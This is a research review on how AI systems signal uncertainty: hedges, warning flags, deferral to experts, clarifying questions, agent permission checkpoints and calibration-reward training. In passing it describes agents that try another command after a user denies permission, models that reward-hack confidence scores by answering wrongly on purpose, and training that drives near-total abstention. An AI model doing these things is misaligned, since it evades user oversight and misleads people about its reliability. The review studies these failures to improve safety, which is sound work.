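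There is little direct evidence on whether people stop noticing hedges or disclaimers after weeks of use. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) calls for studies that follow users over time. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), people's trust fell over 15 examples, but the decline was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included the experimental conditions. Even a clear decline in trust would not show that people were paying less attention to the system's warnings.

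*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) attributes the weakness of AI disclaimers to habituation. However, the study did not measure how responses changed with repetition, and its 52 participants each rated only about ten short texts. Its question about the disclaimer's influence also can't have measured that influence very well, because participants gave almost the same rating when a disclaimer appeared above an AI text (3.11 out of 5) as when there was no disclaimer (3.12).

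The longest test is a two-week field study, *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), which gave 45 frequent users of ChatGPT or Claude a browser extension in which a second model checked each answer for problems such as overconfidence, likely fabrication and flattery. In the first week, the extension recorded its findings without showing them. In the second, it displayed them under each answer and flagged 43.9% of answers.

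Nearly everyone said the flags had made them more aware of possible harms, and 33 of the 45 thought the number of flags was about right. But their messages to the chatbot changed little. Users asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot after 8.7% of the hidden flags and 10.8% of the visible ones, which was not a significant difference. When the flags were visible, users challenged or corrected the chatbot more often (6.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% when they were hidden) but asked for sources less often.

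The study could not detect checks that participants made in another browser tab. It also had no comparison group. Participants earned a bonus for rating at least 25 flags, so they probably paid more attention than ordinary users would. Elangovan and colleagues compared the first week as a whole with the second, so their results don't show whether attention faded during the second week.

A longer study would also have to separate two explanations for fading attention. People may learn that most warnings are false, or they may stop noticing any message that looks the same every time, even if it is usually true. A more accurate detector would solve the first problem but not necessarily the second.

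### What an unflagged answer comes to mean

If some answers carry warnings, people may start to read the rest as safe. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes this *implied truth effect*, which Pennycook and colleagues found with misinformation labels. When some content carried a label, people trusted unlabelled content more because they assumed it had passed a check. A participant in *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), a study of a tool that highlights fallacies in online text, worried that readers would assume the unhighlighted passages were fine.

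Some extra trust in unflagged answers is justified. In the example, 5% of all answers are wrong, but only 1.2% of unflagged answers are wrong at the middle threshold and 3.0% at the high threshold. Someone who used to check half of all answers at random would have caught about 25 of the 50 errors. If she now checks only the answers flagged at the high threshold, she will catch 21. This may be worthwhile because she makes about 30 checks instead of 500, but she should know that the other 29 errors are among the answers she no longer checks.

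Users of the browser extension described a similar change. One felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged", and another said that without the tool "I sometimes don't think to check". On average, participants reported verifying information and seeking other viewpoints less often in the week with visible flags, although only the second drop was statistically significant. But the extension put a green "No issues detected" label on answers that passed, so this is evidence about explicit reassurance more than about the absence of a warning.

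### A few specific warnings or constant hedging?

A hedge on every answer can't help anyone choose which answers to check. It may make people more careful in general, as the first-person hedges in Kim's study seemed to, but people who use the system every day may get used to it.

Specific information about risks lowers trust more than a general disclaimer does. In an experiment with 500 people, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared a standard disclaimer with cards describing particular risks of language models. The cards moderately lowered trust in AI for health information (by 0.45 standard deviations), and cards about health risks lowered it further than general ones. They also changed people's preference between AI and web search for medical questions, but people still preferred AI for emotional companionship. However, the cards did not make people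 more confident about when to rely on AI, and the experiment did not test whether people made better decisions about when to rely on it. It is also unknown whether the effect would last with repeated use.

Specific warnings can fail too. The browser extension identified the problem and highlighted the passage, but it did not significantly increase scrutiny. One reason may be that it flagged more than 40% of answers, often for the same problem several times in a row. Counting such repeats as one warning would have cut the number of warnings by 29%. Relevance also seems to matter, since users found 80% of the flags for overconfidence helpful but only 42% of those for humanlike language. The highlighted words in Villavicencio and colleagues' study were more specific still, but they raised agreement with wrong answers as well as right ones. People who saw them were also more confident in their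 final answers than people who saw step scores.

Developers therefore have a stronger reason to make warnings specific than to make them rare. Removing warnings makes the rest more believable only if most of those removed are false, and each true warning removed leaves an unmarked error among the answers users have learned to trust.

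## What can a system do besides saying it is unsure?

A warning helps only if the user notices it, believes it and acts on it. A system near the limits of its competence can also decline to answer, hand the case to a person, ask a question, hold back its advice, stop and wait, or deliver only the part of the result it is sure of. These actions depend less on the user than a warning does, but people don't always respond to them as designers expect.

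### Handing the case to a person

A system that abstains whenever its confidence is low ignores whether anyone else would do better. *Learning to defer* builds that comparison into training. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, use past cases for which they have both the true answer and an expert's decision. From these they train a classifier *h*, which predicts the answer, and a rejector *r*, which chooses whether the classifier or the expert should decide. For a case *x* with true answer *y* and expert's answer *m*, the goal is to minimise the error rate of the pair:

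L(*h*, *r*) = P(*r*(*x*) = 0 and *h*(*x*) ≠ *y*) + P(*r*(*x*) = 1 and *m* ≠ *y*)

A rule *r* assigns each case *x* to the classifier (*r*(*x*) = 0) or to an expert (*r*(*x*) = 1). The error rate is lowest if the rule assigns a case to the expert exactly when the expert is more likely than the classifier to be right.

Engineers can't train a model on this formula directly, because a small change in the model usually leaves a yes-or-no handover as it was and so gives the training nothing to follow. Mozannar and Sontag instead treat "defer" as one more possible answer and minimise a smoother loss:

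loss = −log *p*(*y*) − [*m* = *y*] × log *p*(defer)

The bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise, so the model learns to put probability on "defer" in cases like those the expert got right. Suppose a scan has a 70% chance of being benign and a 30% chance of being malignant, and radiologists are right about 80% of such scans. The loss is lowest when the model splits its probability in the ratio 70:30:80. That puts 39% on benign, 17% on malignant and 44% on "defer", so the scan goes to a radiologist.

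The best-known medical result came from CoDoC, a system that learns when to accept a diagnostic model's reading and when to leave the case to the usual clinical process. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham et al., 2023) compared it with UK breast screening, in which two people read each scan and an arbiter settles disagreements. CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives for the same rate of missed cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. The researchers used stored mammograms in what Google DeepMind (2023) described as hypothetical medical settings, so no clinician received a case that CoDoC had passed on.

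Later work applied the idea to other diseases. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) describes a system for grading liver scarring that reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%. Deferral is useful here because radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, while the model was better at early scarring.

The main drawback of referring cases to experts is the time it takes them. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, found that an ordinary learning-to-defer system referred 69% of patients to experts when looking for fluid around the lungs. A version that also used the model's uncertainty referred 36% and had the same F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms in one number.

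### What people make of a withheld answer

Calculations like these assume that a clinician who receives a deferred case judges it as well as if the AI had never been involved. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested that assumption with clinicians who had to decide which of several conditions a patient had and how to treat them. The AI showed its predictions for some conditions and withheld those that were likely to be wrong. Withholding undid part of the harm that wrong predictions caused. But these clinicians also missed more conditions, and left more untreated, than clinicians who worked without AI.

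The clinicians had confirmed in a knowledge check that the AI was expressing no opinion on the withheld conditions. Many apparently still took its silence as a sign that nothing was wrong, much as readers trust text without a warning label. This is a particular danger with partial results, because a list of three findings looks complete unless it also names the two conditions the system didn't assess. More training might reduce the problem, but these clinicians had already learned the rule from the check.

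What a system shows people when it declines a case also affects how well they judge it. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), people classified conservation data with help from a system that deferred some cases to them. They did best when they were told that the system had deferred but not shown its prediction. Apparently, seeing a doubtful prediction can worsen the judgment of someone able to decide the case alone.

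Many chatbot users can't judge the case alone, so a system that refuses to answer them needs to refer them elsewhere. A referral helps only those who follow it. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, put a link to supporting information beside every paragraph of an AI's recommendations, and participants opened at least one link for fewer than half of the responses. Consulting a person takes more effort than clicking a link, and the user may have to pay or wait. Referral to a person probably works best when the system does part of the work, for example by giving the user the exact question to ask.

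### Asking a question first

A clarifying question is useful when a system lacks information, such as which of two meanings a request has. The system has to detect the gap first, and models often don't. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* used a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI must pick it out and place it. Shown pictures of the pieces, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5 asked about twice as often on turns that the original AI player had got wrong (22.3%) as on turns it had got right (11.1%).

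The models' stated uncertainty rose steadily as instructions became vaguer. When the researchers instead added pieces that looked like the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50% but uncertainty barely changed. The models often became nearly as sure of a single wrong piece as they had been of the right one, rather than dividing their belief among the lookalikes, so their stated uncertainty would not have signaled a need to ask for clarification.

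A precise description of what the AI has done can expose a mistake even when the AI is confident. People who saw only the AI's ordinary messages accepted 78% of its wrong moves. When the messages also described the chosen piece exactly, people accepted 57% of wrong moves and still accepted right moves as often as before (79%). Hedges placed by using the correct solution lowered acceptance of wrong moves further, to 36%, but an AI can describe its choice without having the solution. The description only helps users who know what the right piece looks like, so it helps someone who gave an instruction more than someone who asked a factual question.

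Asking people questions first can also make them less careful with the system's answer. Zheng and colleagues had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone received three recommendations, two of which broke one of the stated requirements. One response, for instance, proposed a lock that the participant could install alone, as they wanted, but that would arrive after the deadline.

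| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a response | 81 s | 55 s |
| Accepted a correct response unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty response unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Satisfied with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

Acceptance rose by about the same amount for correct and faulty responses. Some of this rise was reasonable, because the questions led to recommendations that fitted people's preferences better. Participants correctly named the fault in 30% of responses, down from 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

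More troublingly, participants who answered questions accepted 60% of responses with a fault on a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% of those with a fault elsewhere. They seem to have treated a topic as settled once they had discussed it. Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether the conversation caused this or whether it came from participants seeing their own preferences in the text. In either case, an assistant that asks a question should check its answer on that topic against the user's other requirements, because the user is less likely to do so.

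### Making people answer before they see the advice

A system can also withhold its answer for a while to make the user think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such *cognitive forcing functions* with 199 people in the US. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient to replace in a quarter of the meals.

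In one forcing design, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's and could then change it. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third they had to click a button to get it. Other participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately, and some of them also saw a percentage when the AI was uncertain. The results didn't differ significantly among the three forcing designs. They also didn't differ significantly between the two immediate designs, so the percentage had no detectable effect.

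| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the system complex (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| Would like to use it often (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance but hardly changed overall accuracy. Judging from the figures, people did slightly worse when the AI was right, finding the ingredient in about 67% of those meals, compared with 72% without forcing. If both effects stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, forcing would lower users' overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 80% of the time. This rough estimate suggests using the delay only when the system is likely to be wrong.

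Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by *need for cognition*, a measure of how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of complete answers that were right from 2% to 11% among people high on the scale and from 3% to 6% among the rest, but the second change was not significant. Both groups still got better at finding the right ingredient, by 21 percentage points among people high on the scale and 17 among the rest. Those high on the scale gained more overall, though the size of the gap depends on the measure.

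People rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex. They also gave them lower ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system, but those differences could have been due to chance. People who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its design by user ratings would probably choose one that encourages overreliance.

Answering before seeing an AI's advice protects people only if they can come up with an answer of their own. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. For part of each match, a team agreed on its own answer, saw two agents' answers with their stated confidence and explanations, and then made a final decision. The teams were right 43% of the time before the advice and 82% after it. They gave up a right answer for an agent's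 wrong one in only 1.7% of the cases where they could have.

In about half the cases, though, the team had no answer or wasn't confident in it, and it then adopted an agent's answer 96% of the time. Teams also had trouble abandoning a wrong answer once they had committed to it. When one agent agreed with the team's mistake and the other had the right answer, the team failed to switch to the right one 64.5% of the time. No team saw the advice first, so we can't tell from the tournaments how much the order contributed to these results. The results do suggest that making people answer first does little to help those who defer because they lack knowledge.

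### Stopping a long task at a checkpoint

In another part of the quiz, agents could answer without asking their teams once they were confident enough. Of these answers, 29% were wrong, compared with 20% for the human players. Teams could mute an agent for the rest of the match, and eight of the nine teams scored more by doing so than they would have by leaving the agents on. However, 73% of the decisions to mute came later than the ideal moment. Some delay was inevitable because that ideal assumes perfect foresight, but agents had often lost their teams points before teams muted them.

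An agent that stops at a checkpoint, such as to ask for clarification, gives the user a chance to step in earlier. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, in data from late 2025 and early 2026. According to Cosmic, a software vendor that reported the study's figures, Claude Code asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

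| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

When Claude stops to ask a question, it mostly requests something only the user can supply. Doubt about its own ability to do the task is not among its common reasons for stopping. Users most often interrupted Claude to provide missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), so it also failed to stop in places where it needed help. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask at the wrong moments. Anthropic also used Claude to classify the sessions.

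There is less evidence on whether users answer carefully. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in, though experienced users may also have been giving the agent harder tasks. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

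*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of accidents involving agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so even an attentive user could not have made an informed decision. Some reports involved both problems. Because the reports cover only accidents, they can't show how often approval fails.

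*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that they relied heavily on asking the user. Often the only alternative was a second model that approved actions automatically, and users had little or no control over it. A better permission request would describe the consequences of the action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) has people without a software background write rules about spending, sending, deleting and access to private information, which the agent can apply without asking each time.

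Checkpoints could also be much rarer. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible, such as emailing a customer, so an agent that asked only before those would stop about eight times in 1,000 actions. It would miss some serious mistakes, since a reversible action can do damage before anyone reverses it. A user's refusal must cover the aim as well as the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way after a user denies permission, so an agent refused one command may run a different one with the same effect.

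### Backing up the driver

All these checkpoints fail if nobody reads them. Designers can instead build the system so that safety doesn't depend on anyone heeding a signal. The minimum risk manoeuvre does this when a takeover request goes unanswered. Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, went further and reversed the roles, so that the person drives and the car takes over when the person is distracted.

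In one study, 91 students used a desktop driving simulator for drives of under three minutes while doing a number task on a laptop. Some supervised a car that drove itself, with or without a hand on the wheel. Others drove the car themselves, either with no automation or with a backup that took control after they had looked away for 3 seconds. One version of the backup also waited until the car was about to leave the road or hit something. Half the drivers with a backup saw a display of its status, and the other half believed they were driving an ordinary car.

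A fallen tree and then a stalled motorcycle blocked the lane. The researchers had programmed the automation to drive through both, as if it had failed to detect them.

| | Supervised automation | Backup | No automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers analysed | 26 | 51 | 12 |
| Time distracted | 75% | 54% | 53% |
| No attempt to avoid the obstacle | 16 of 52 (31%) | 3 of 102 (3%) | – |
| Collisions | Not reported | 45 of 102 | 0 of 24 |

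The drop from 31% to 3% is the study's main result, and it fits the evidence that people are poor at supervising a machine that rarely fails. But the result is much less impressive given that drivers with the backup hit almost half the obstacles, while those with no automation hit none. In 19 of the collisions, the driver was trying to avoid the obstacle but couldn't get control back from the car. Cabrall and colleagues attribute another 18 to malfunctions in the simulated system, and in 5 they hadn't observed whether the driver was aware of the obstacle.

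The experiment therefore supports keeping people engaged by letting them drive, but not the claim that this backup made them safer. Drivers with the backup spent less time off the road than those without automation (4% compared with 7%). The paper calls that difference significant, but its table gives a p-value of 0.068, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Making the backup wait for actual danger reduced its time in control from 56% to 17%, with no significant increase in time off the road. Drivers who could see its status also preferred this version, rating it 6.3 out of 10 compared with 3.9. Hiding the status, which is meant to keep people from relying on the backup, made no measurable difference. An owner would probably discover the backup within weeks, and a three-minute simulator test can't show what would happen then.

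For software agents, the equivalent is to let mistakes happen where they do little harm, for example by having the agent work on a copy of the files or giving it no access to payments. This works even when nobody is available to answer the agent's prompts, but someone must have anticipated the danger, just as the simulated backup depended on sensors that could detect the obstacle.

### A question about two medicines

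Suppose someone who takes lithium for bipolar disorder asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Ibuprofen can raise lithium in the blood, sometimes to a toxic level, and the risk depends on the dose and the person's kidneys. The chatbot might give one of three replies.

| Signal | Reply |
|---|---|
| Vague hedge | "I'm not sure, but it seems fine to take them together for a few days." |
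| Specific limit with a next step | "Ibuprofen can raise your lithium to a dangerous level. I can't judge your risk without knowing your dose and kidney function. Don't combine them until you have asked a pharmacist, who can also suggest another painkiller." |
| Abstention | "I can't advise on combining medicines." |

Kim's study of medical questions is the best evidence on how people respond to a vague hedge. When the AI was wrong and hedged in the first person, 48% of people's final answers were still wrong, so about half of the people who read such a hedge might take the ibuprofen.

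In the same experiment, people with no AI got 35% of those questions wrong, so abstention should do better here. It would do worse where the chatbot's answer was right, since people without AI got 22% of those questions wrong, compared with 11% for people who saw a hedged answer. On these figures, abstaining would lead to fewer mistakes than hedging when the answer has less than about a 53% chance of being right. That threshold treats all mistakes as equally bad, and it should be higher when a wrong answer could lead to lithium poisoning. It also assumes that people search as diligently as Kim's participants did. Someone with a sore knee late at night may take the tablet without searching, or interpret the refusal as meaning that there is no particular danger, as the clinicians seem to have done with withheld predictions.

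The specific reply should work best, because it warns even users who never call the pharmacist and tells those who do call what to ask. The evidence is indirect, since none of these experiments compared the three replies, but its parts have some support. Precise descriptions helped people reject wrong moves, and having a better source also helped. If the chatbot instead asked about dose and kidney function first, it could give a more useful answer, but Zheng's results suggest that the user would check that answer less. Asking the user to guess first would be pointless, since they don't know the answer.

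However, a model can write the specific reply only if it knows about the interaction. If it has wrongly learned that the two drugs are safe together, it will neither hedge nor abstain. A developer could therefore check every question that names two medicines against a drug interaction database, however confident the model is. The system would show the pharmacist referral when the database lists a risk or lacks one of the drugs. Showing the referral on every such question would be simpler, but most combinations people ask about may be harmless, and users would then learn to ignore it.

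## How can a model be trained to signal its limits?

A language model will refer the person taking lithium to a pharmacist only if training has made that kind of reply more likely than a confident guess. Ordinary training often does the opposite, because the usual scoring rules and the people who rate answers both tend to favour a direct answer over a hedge or a refusal.

### Why ordinary training favours guessing

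A model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can be expected to make some errors at this stage even if the text contains none. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model has to memorise them. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday if it knew it, and in three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Such disagreement is a clear sign of uncertainty, but each reply gave only a date, with no mention of doubt.

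Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. In *reinforcement learning*, a scoring rule gives a reward to each answer the model produces, and training makes well-rewarded answers more likely. The usual rule gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is never worse. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who want to rank high on leaderboards therefore have a reason to train models to guess.

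Developers also train models on human preferences. People choose the better of two answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and its scores serve as the reward in training. Zhou and colleagues, who ran the game about obscure capitals, looked for hedges in four public datasets of such choices. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. A reward model trained on these datasets gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

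The difference in the raters' choices is small, and part of it may be reasonable. When Zhou and colleagues had nine models answer exam questions, the hedged answers were right 32% of the time and the confident ones 53%, so a rater who prefers right answers will reject hedged answers more often. The reward model's penalty is harder to justify, because it scored only opening words such as "I think it's", with no answer attached. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and developers may have changed their instructions to raters since then.

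### A penalty for wrong answers

One remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). The expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is positive only when *p*, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model with an 80% chance of being right then gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6. The AA-Omniscience benchmark deducts one point per error, which sets the threshold at 0.5.

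For a user who defers, the right threshold is the accuracy of her next best option. Suppose that when the model abstains, she turns to an alternative that is right with probability *a*. A right answer is then worth 1 to her, a wrong one 0, and an abstention *a*. Subtracting *a* from each value and dividing by 1 − *a* gives 1, −*a*/(1 − *a*) and 0, which is the same rule with *t* = *a*. The penalty for a wrong answer should therefore be 0.43 for someone who would be right 30% of the time alone, and 19 for someone who can ask a pharmacist who is right 95% of the time. The second figure assumes that she does ask and that asking takes no money, time or effort.

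### A reward for honest confidence

A model that states its confidence can serve users with different thresholds, provided the figure is honest. The Brier score rewards honesty. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*, the expected loss is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Only the first term depends on *q*, so the loss is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability.

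Training on this loss alone has a serious flaw, because a model can also avoid any loss by giving an answer it knows is wrong with 0% confidence. An honest answer with an 80% chance of being right loses 0.16 on average. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add a point for a right answer. The expected reward becomes

*p* − (*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

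If the model honestly states its chance of being right, *p*, its expected reward is *p*². That is 0.64 for an answer with an 80% chance of being right, 0.36 for one with a 60% chance, and 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. Damani and colleagues call this method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

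Small changes to the formula can break it. If the Brier loss counts double, the expected reward with honest confidence is 2*p*² − *p*. This is negative when *p* is below 50%, so the model would do better to answer such questions wrongly on purpose. The logarithmic loss, another common score for forecasts, has the same problem below about 65%. Tan, Lin and colleagues call this *confidence reward hacking* in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). They prove that to prevent it, the Brier loss must count no more than correctness. They also saw models exploit the flawed formulas on real datasets, though only on some questions.

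*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the Brier reward, correctness minus the Brier loss, is a suitably weighted average of the threshold penalty rule over users with every threshold from 0 to 1. Each of these users sees an answer only if the model's stated confidence is above her threshold. A developer who knows the user's threshold can train on the penalty directly, while one who doesn't can use the Brier reward to train the model to state its confidence.

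### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The model wrote an answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty, then a confidence figure. They compared it with a model rewarded only for right answers, and also tested both on six datasets not used in training.

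| | Before training | Rewarded for right answers only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Unfamiliar datasets: accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Unfamiliar datasets: calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Unfamiliar datasets: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

On familiar questions, RLCR removed nearly all the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar questions, the model's stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average. That was much better than with the ordinary reward, which left the model worse calibrated than before training. Discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, hardly fell. This is encouraging because calibration is easier to repair afterwards than discrimination.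 Transfer was weaker in a second experiment, where the model was trained on mathematics. AUROC, which measures discrimination, fell from 0.67 on mathematics to 0.60 on other subjects, and calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.25.

Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Leaving the analysis out of the RLCR model's replies raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09 and made the replies less than half as long.

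Other researchers have found accuracy and calibration harder to train together than the formula suggests. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that the adjustments that raise accuracy conflict with those that reduce calibration error. They trained the two separately and report better calibration than the other methods they compared, with no loss of accuracy. This is consistent with the derivation, which shows where the reward is highest but not how easily training gets there.

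The model's initial confidence figures also matter, because reinforcement learning can only reward figures that the model already produces. If a model nearly always states 95%, there are few other figures to reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a round of fine-tuning that corrects this before reinforcement learning begins. The fine-tuning improved the calibration and discrimination of five training methods across 16 benchmarks without reducing accuracy. When Damani and colleagues used a similar round of fine-tuning, their mathematics model gave better confidence figures, but its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

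### Training a model to follow a threshold

Wu and colleagues tried training one model to follow whatever threshold the prompt stated, but it behaved much the same at every threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to how the training method, GRPO, scales rewards. GRPO samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the answers in a group are wrong and half are abstentions. The rewards are −1 and 0 with a threshold of 0.5, and −9 and 0 with a threshold of 0.9. After scaling, both pairs become −1 and +1, so the model is not trained to treat errors as worse at the higher threshold.

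*KARL* (2026) reports another problem with the same division. In a group that contains only wrong answers and abstentions, abstaining is always reinforced, however small the penalty for errors. Early in training, when the model is often wrong, it can start abstaining on nearly everything and never recover.

He and colleagues left out the division. They also scaled down the rewards at high thresholds as training went on, because the penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%. With these changes, a model with 4 billion parameters learned to abstain more often at higher thresholds. Raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased its abstention rate across eight benchmarks from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave from about 68% to 81%. On competition mathematics, low thresholds led the model to drop many wrong answers while keeping nearly all its right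 ones.

However, that 81% average is short of the 90% the prompt demanded, and the gap is much larger on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, a 30-billion-parameter version got 8.3% right when it had to answer everything. The paper's figures imply that when it could abstain, its accuracy on the questions it answered averaged only about 9% across thresholds from 10% to 90%. It abstained more often than a model without this training, which limited the number of wrong answers, but it could hardly distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. He and colleagues note that errors on such questions usually come from missing knowledge, which leaves the model little basis for separating good answers from bad. A high threshold in the prompt would therefore be likely to give false assurance to a person asking about an obscure fact.

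All these models are small by the standards of late 2026. Larger ones may discriminate better, but on SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy fell short of the threshold by almost the same average amount at 4 billion parameters (0.38) as at 30 billion (0.37).

### Rewarding what the reader concludes

A well-calibrated confidence score doesn't help readers who misunderstand or ignore it, and a long, fluent explanation may weaken a hedge. Some researchers therefore base the training reward on what a reader believes or decides after seeing the answer, so that it reflects the effects of tone, length and detail as well as explicit hedges.

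Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, applied this to whole paragraphs, using Llama 2 7B:

1. The model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic. Another model merged them into a summary that expressed more confidence in claims that appeared more often.
2. They fine-tuned Llama on the summaries, so that it learned to hedge.
3. In reinforcement learning, a simulated reader used Llama's paragraph to answer a related trivia question, giving a probability for each possible answer. The reward was the logarithm of the probability on the right one.

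If the evidence supports one answer at 60% and another at 30%, the best paragraph leaves the reader with those probabilities. Deliberate errors lower the logarithmic reward because they leave the reader with little probability on the truth. The paragraph can also give readers a list of plausible answers to check when they would otherwise get a refusal.

Human and simulated readers made better-calibrated forecasts from these paragraphs than from those of a model trained only to be factual, and those forecasts were at least as accurate. The hedging also carried over to biographies, which the model had not been trained on. But hedged claims could still be false. In a biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, who is South African, the model wrote that it was uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland.

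In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) used a simulated listener that accepted or rejected each answer. They hid the answer itself, so the listener had to judge by the surrounding wording. Training favoured right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected. Rejected right answers ranked below both, and accepted wrong answers ranked lowest.

Five human annotators judged Mistral-7B's answers to questions they could not answer themselves. Before training, they accepted 32 of 42 wrong answers and 31 of 37 right ones. After training, they accepted 17 of 41 wrong answers and 30 of 37 right ones. The improvement is large, but five people are too few to say much about users in general. Some of the improvement probably came from refusals rather than better hedges, because in a larger automated test the trained model gave no answer 25% of the time, compared with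 less than 1% before training.

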